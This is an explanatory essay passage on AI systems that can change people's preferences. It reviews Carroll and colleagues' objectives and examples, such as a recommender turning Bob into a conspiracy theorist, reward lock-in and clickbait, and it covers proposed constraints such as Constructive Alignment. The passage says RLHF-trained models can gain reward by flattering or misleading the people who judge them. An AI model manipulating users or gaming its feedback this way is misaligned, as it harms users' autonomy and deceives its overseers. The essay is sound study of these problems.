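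We also need to know how Bob would have changed without the system to say that it influenced him. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with the inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person's reward function if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it has such an influence. This definition covers side effects as well as deliberate steering.

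As with the thirsty mouse, including θ in the state doesn't settle whose evaluation should count. If the reward for each step is based on Bob's cognitive state at that step, it leaves out the −100 that natural Bob would give each step after he becomes a conspiracy theorist.

### Letting each self evaluate its own time

The real-time objective maximises the sum of R(t; θ_t), so each self evaluates the steps it lives through. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do something close to this, because they add up clicks and other engagement as they occur. Bob's totals are as follows.

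| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Natural Bob rates the first conspiracy theory −100, but by the second step he is a conspiracy theorist and his rating is 100. With a horizon of three or more steps, the system does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him that way.

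A defender of the real-time objective can reply that Bob is better off if these numbers are right, and that if natural Bob objected more strongly, he should have given the first step a much lower score. But if natural Bob can lower his score to get the outcome he wants, the other Bob can raise his in response, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. The reply also assumes that a point means the same to both of them.

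This assumption matters even when the selves agree. In another of the paper's examples, the original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and the influenced self scores them 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The real-time objective therefore favours influence that neither self wants, much as a hedonistic agent adopts whatever goal is easiest to satisfy. The numbers represent what the person wants the system to do, so the higher total can't be defended as making her happier, as it could be if they measured happiness.

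### Serving the preferences a person starts with

One remedy is to judge every outcome by the person's initial preferences, maximising the sum of R(t; θ₀). A developer does roughly this if she learns a reward function from a user and then trains a system to maximise it over long conversations. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone.

If the user starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one. Even if he gave up the theories by chance, the system would show them to him again until he believed them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Having the system relearn his preferences later may not help, since by then he may say he wants to stay as he is. They also describe a therapy chatbot whose user starts by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximised this user's initial reward function would encourage those patterns, even if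 he would otherwise have come to question them.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it and value each time step of that life at −10. Suppose that he initially values each such step at 10, that he always values each step of any other life at 0, and that encouragement takes effect one step later. If the assistant encourages him constantly for 11 steps, he spends ten of them as a poet. Those ten steps are worth 100 by his initial preferences and −100 by the preferences he has as a poet.

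An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one. It would do the same even if each step were worth −1,000 to the unhappy Derek, because it doesn't count his evaluations. Some people will think a good friend would encourage him, since Derek knew poetry might not make him happy, but a friend would presumably let him stop.

### Long horizons and short ones

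Carroll and colleagues prove that the incentive in Bob's case is common under the real-time objective. Their Theorem 1 covers finite DR-MDPs with two cognitive states, no randomness, and an influencing action that the system can't undo. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the influence than any policy earns without it, then every optimal policy influences the person when the horizon is long enough.

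The proof compares a fixed loss of reward with a gain that grows at every step. If influencing someone loses 50 points in total and raises her reward from 2 to 2.1 per step, the gain makes up the loss after 500 steps. Any lasting gain per step, however small, will eventually outweigh the loss. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system does nothing, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also doesn't imply that the influence is bad, since a tutor who gives a pupil a lasting love of mathematics could meet the same conditions.

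A short horizon can prevent slow forms of influence, but it can also leave out the harm they do. Suppose a trusting user gets 3 from a clickbait item and 2 from a news item. One clickbait item permanently disillusions her, and news is then worth 1 to her and clickbait 0. A recommender with a horizon of one step would show her clickbait first. Over five steps, she would then get at most 3 + 4 × 1 = 7, while news throughout would give her 10. A recommender with a horizon of five steps would show her news four times and then clickbait, for a total of 11, because nothing after the last step counts. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

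As the planning horizon gets longer, influencing a person can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then gains 9 on the third and one point less on each step after that, while leaving the person alone gains 1 per step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A longer horizon could also replace one kind of influence with another. For example, a recommender might stop using clickbait but start making users addicted.

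A system's planning horizon can even be unclear. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by the predicted watch time for the whole session. Such a system makes only one choice at a time. But if engineers keep retraining the predictor on data from the system's latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up with the policy a long-horizon planner would have chosen. Carroll and colleagues note that real recommender systems meet these conditions only roughly.

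### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight objectives. In the table, p_t(θ) is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t if the system did nothing, and θ\* is a cognitive state the designer has chosen. For the first seven objectives, the system maximises the expected value of the formula.

| Objective | Formula | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(t; θ_t) | Each self lives through its own steps | Rewards changing people into selves that give higher scores |
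| Final | Σ R(t; θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores every self except the one the system ends up with |
| Initial | Σ R(t; θ₀) | Later selves can't distort the evaluation | Locks preferences in, and can still change them |
| Natural shifts | Σ Σ p_t(θ) · R(t; θ) | People should be able to change as they would have anyway | Can still cause influence, and gives up on improving on natural change |
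| Constrained real-time | Σ R(t; θ_t), using only policies that leave the evolution of θ as it would be under inaction | Rules out influence altogether | Also rules out good influence, and may leave little to do |
| Myopic | R(t; θ_t) for the current step only | The system can't plan to exploit future selves | Allows immediate influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Σ R(t; θ\*) | One self may be the right judge | Someone has to pick θ\*, and serving it can still lead away from it |
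| ParetoUD | None; see below | No self should be worse off than if the system did nothing | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective, ParetoUD, selects a policy that meets two conditions. The policy must be unambiguously desirable, meaning that its expected total under every θ is at least as high as that of inaction. It must also be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy raises the total for one θ without lowering it for another. Unlike a sum over several selves, ParetoUD doesn't require one self's points to be comparable with another's.

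The next table gives the optimal behaviour under each objective. Where several policies are equally good, Carroll and colleagues list the least desirable one.

| Objective | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek | Trusting news reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the end |
| Final | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage him until the last step | News |
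| Initial | Do nothing | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Do nothing | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Do nothing | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Do nothing | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Depends on θ\* | Depends on θ\* | Depends on θ\* |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Leave him alone | News |

The final objective leads to an odd plan for Derek, in which the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops. This restores his old ambition, so he approves of all the time he spent as an unhappy poet. With Bob, a single step is enough to make manipulation optimal, because Bob as a conspiracy theorist rates manipulation at 100, while natural Bob would have rated inaction at only 10.

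Developers usually don't choose among these objectives explicitly, but their training methods often resemble one or another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. It resembles the final objective if we treat each word fragment as a step, since people judge an answer after reading it, and the myopic objective if we treat each answer as a step. Either way, a model can get more reward by flattering or misleading the person who judges it. The resemblance depends on several idealised assumptions, such as that the system can work out a person's cognitive state from what it observes. Without them, the learned reward function would mix the evaluations of different people in different states, and it would be even less clear whom the system was serving.

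### Does every objective fail?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to cause unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their examples show that six of them can cause unwanted influence. Their evidence is weaker that the other two, the constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD, are too cautious. They rate each objective's behaviour in five examples and never rate either of these two as undesirable.

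Suppose a tutor's lessons are worth −1 each to a bored pupil but would turn her into an enthusiast who values them at 5 each. The constrained real-time objective rules out the lessons because they would change her preferences, and ParetoUD rules them out because the bored pupil would rather have none. If tutors and therapists are supposed to change people, both objectives are too cautious to guide them.

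ParetoUD also gives a veto to selves that may never exist, because it counts every cognitive state that the system could bring about. Suppose natural Bob would value science documentaries at 20 per step, but Bob the conspiracy theorist would value them at −150. ParetoUD then forbids the documentaries, even if the system never shows Bob a conspiracy theory. The more ways a system has of corrupting people, the more of its good actions ParetoUD may rule out.

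ParetoUD does permit influence when all the selves agree. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each possible future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either career.

Diana's case is a better argument for the paper's conclusion. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana assigns −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone, while energised Diana assigns them 100 and −100. The rewards and transitions are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, but few would want the system to convert Bob. Any objective that depends only on the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike. Even a weighted average like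 Pettigrew's would favour influence in both cases unless the original self had more than about 65% of the weight.

This argument applies to every formula of that kind, not just the eight. It works because the model omits facts that distinguish the cases, such as that Diana chose to have a trainer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a richer description of the state could include these facts, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice.

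The examples are also very simple, so they can prove that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail in use. The most realistic case in the paper is a thought experiment based on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Each dish is worth 25 points and needs three onions and one plate. The human player also gets a bonus of θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate, and doing either task makes her like that task more.

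Suppose she starts out caring only about plates. A robot that maximises her real-time or final reward has an incentive to block the plates until she delivers onions instead, because she can earn up to 3 bonus points per dish instead of 1. A robot that maximises her initial reward would keep her away from the onions so that she never comes to care about them. The example assumes that speed doesn't matter. If blocking the plates made the team deliver even one dish fewer, losing 26 points, the robot would need at least 13 more dishes to make up for it. In practice, an influence incentive may be too weak to change what the robot does.

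### What counts as doing nothing?

Both cautious objectives compare the system with inaction, but a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because they expect a feed ranked by users' votes to show news by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

The choice of default makes a large difference. Suppose the default is clickbait instead, with the same numbers as before. The trusting user rates clickbait 3 and news 2, so she rates a policy of showing her news below the default, and ParetoUD forbids it. The constrained real-time objective has to reproduce the changes the default would cause, so the system must first show her clickbait and disillusion her, and only then can it switch to news.

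Even when it is clear what the default is, it may be harmful. Kanwal and Tran point out that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide if a person is already on a path involving addiction or violence. They also criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often. Inaction always passes ParetoUD's test because the test compares inaction with itself. Kanwal and Tran say it passes because it leaves the person's reward unchanged, but a person's preferences may change considerably while the system does nothing.

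### Preferences about one's own preferences

People also care about how they change. A smoker may want to lose her desire for cigarettes, and she may accept being persuaded to give it up but not being deceived into it. The reward functions in a DR-MDP evaluate states and actions, so they can express such preferences only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting the reward functions also evaluate changes from one θ to another.

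Adding such preferences to the sum wouldn't be enough. Suppose natural Bob assigns an extra −500 to being turned into a conspiracy theorist. The first influencing step then scores −600 by his preferences, but each later one still scores 100 by the conspiracy theorist's. Over eight steps, influence totals 100 and inaction totals 80. His objection therefore only raises the number of steps needed for influence to score higher from three to eight. For the objection to hold over any number of steps, a designer would have to treat it as a limit on what the system may do, rather than as another term in the sum.

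Such a limit still needs a rule for which changes are acceptable. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. One test, which Carroll and colleagues take from Paul and Sunstein, is whether the person thinks afterwards that she is better off. Bob's change would pass this test, because he is glad to have become a conspiracy theorist. Pettigrew proposes a stricter test, which requires the person to approve of the change both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to policies with many steps.

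The stricter test protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana, who objects while she is tired. Approval alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases, no matter when the person gives it. A test that distinguishes them has to depend on something else, such as whether the system misled the person or what the person chose to use it for.

### Norms for the system's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, because they change over time and depend on context. It also argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a utility function can't always represent those values. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow normative standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate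 and agree on them. A system with a narrow task would follow standards for that task, while a general assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant.

This approach can treat Bob and Diana differently, because encouraging a reluctant client is part of a personal trainer's job, but turning people into conspiracy theorists is not part of a recommender's job. It could also help Alice's assistant. For example, people might agree that an assistant should ask her to confirm that she wants to cancel her earlier instruction and then respect her answer.

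Someone still has to write the standards, and people who disagree about Alice may also disagree about what a good assistant would do for her. The systems that the standards govern can also change the standards. If millions of people use assistants that flatter them, they may come to see flattery as part of an assistant's job. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a DR-MDP could represent a group by letting θ stand for its collective preferences, but we would then have to decide which of the group's θs should count.

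### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran regard influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they try to regulate it. In their framework, which they call Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The system should keep conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values below a set limit.
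- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, she should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should stay close to where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not be expected to increase her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment.** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

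Epistemic integrity is the most useful addition for distinguishing Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, the system may not make Bob believe them, however happy he would be afterwards. But it can nudge Diana to exercise without misleading her. The constraint requires someone to decide what counts as a factual error, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited. The constraint also doesn't cover influence that works without false beliefs, such as making someone addicted to a game.

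Bounded influence has a more flexible baseline than inaction. For an educational system, the baseline could be what a human tutor would do. With π as the system's policy and π₀ as the baseline, the constraint measures the gap at each step as

Δ(t) = distance between the average θ_t under π and the average θ_t under π₀

It requires the sum of these gaps to be at most B, and each one to be below δ_max.

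This formula has some unintended effects. The sum counts a lasting change again at every step. If a pupil's interest in mathematics rises to 0.1 above the baseline and stays there, a budget of B = 2 is used up after 20 steps, although she changed only once. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but it restricts only how far her preferences are from the baseline, so with δ_max = 0.2 they may move by 0.19 in a single step.

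Comparing averages can also hide large changes. Suppose a recommender is equally likely to move a politically neutral person from 0 to −1 or to 1, while the baseline would leave her at 0. The average is 0 in both cases, so the measured influence is zero. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, this would count as influence, because the definition compares the probabilities of whole sequences of cognitive states.

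Kanwal and Tran offer the framework as a starting point. They leave open how to measure preferences and well-being, which baseline to use and where to set the limits, and they don't test it on people or in simulations. The constraints can conflict. When Alice asks for fast food, inner coherence may favour reminding her of her health, while keeping her options open may favour placing the order. Reflective endorsement depends on who Alice has become by the end of the period, and the assistant's answer today may help determine that.
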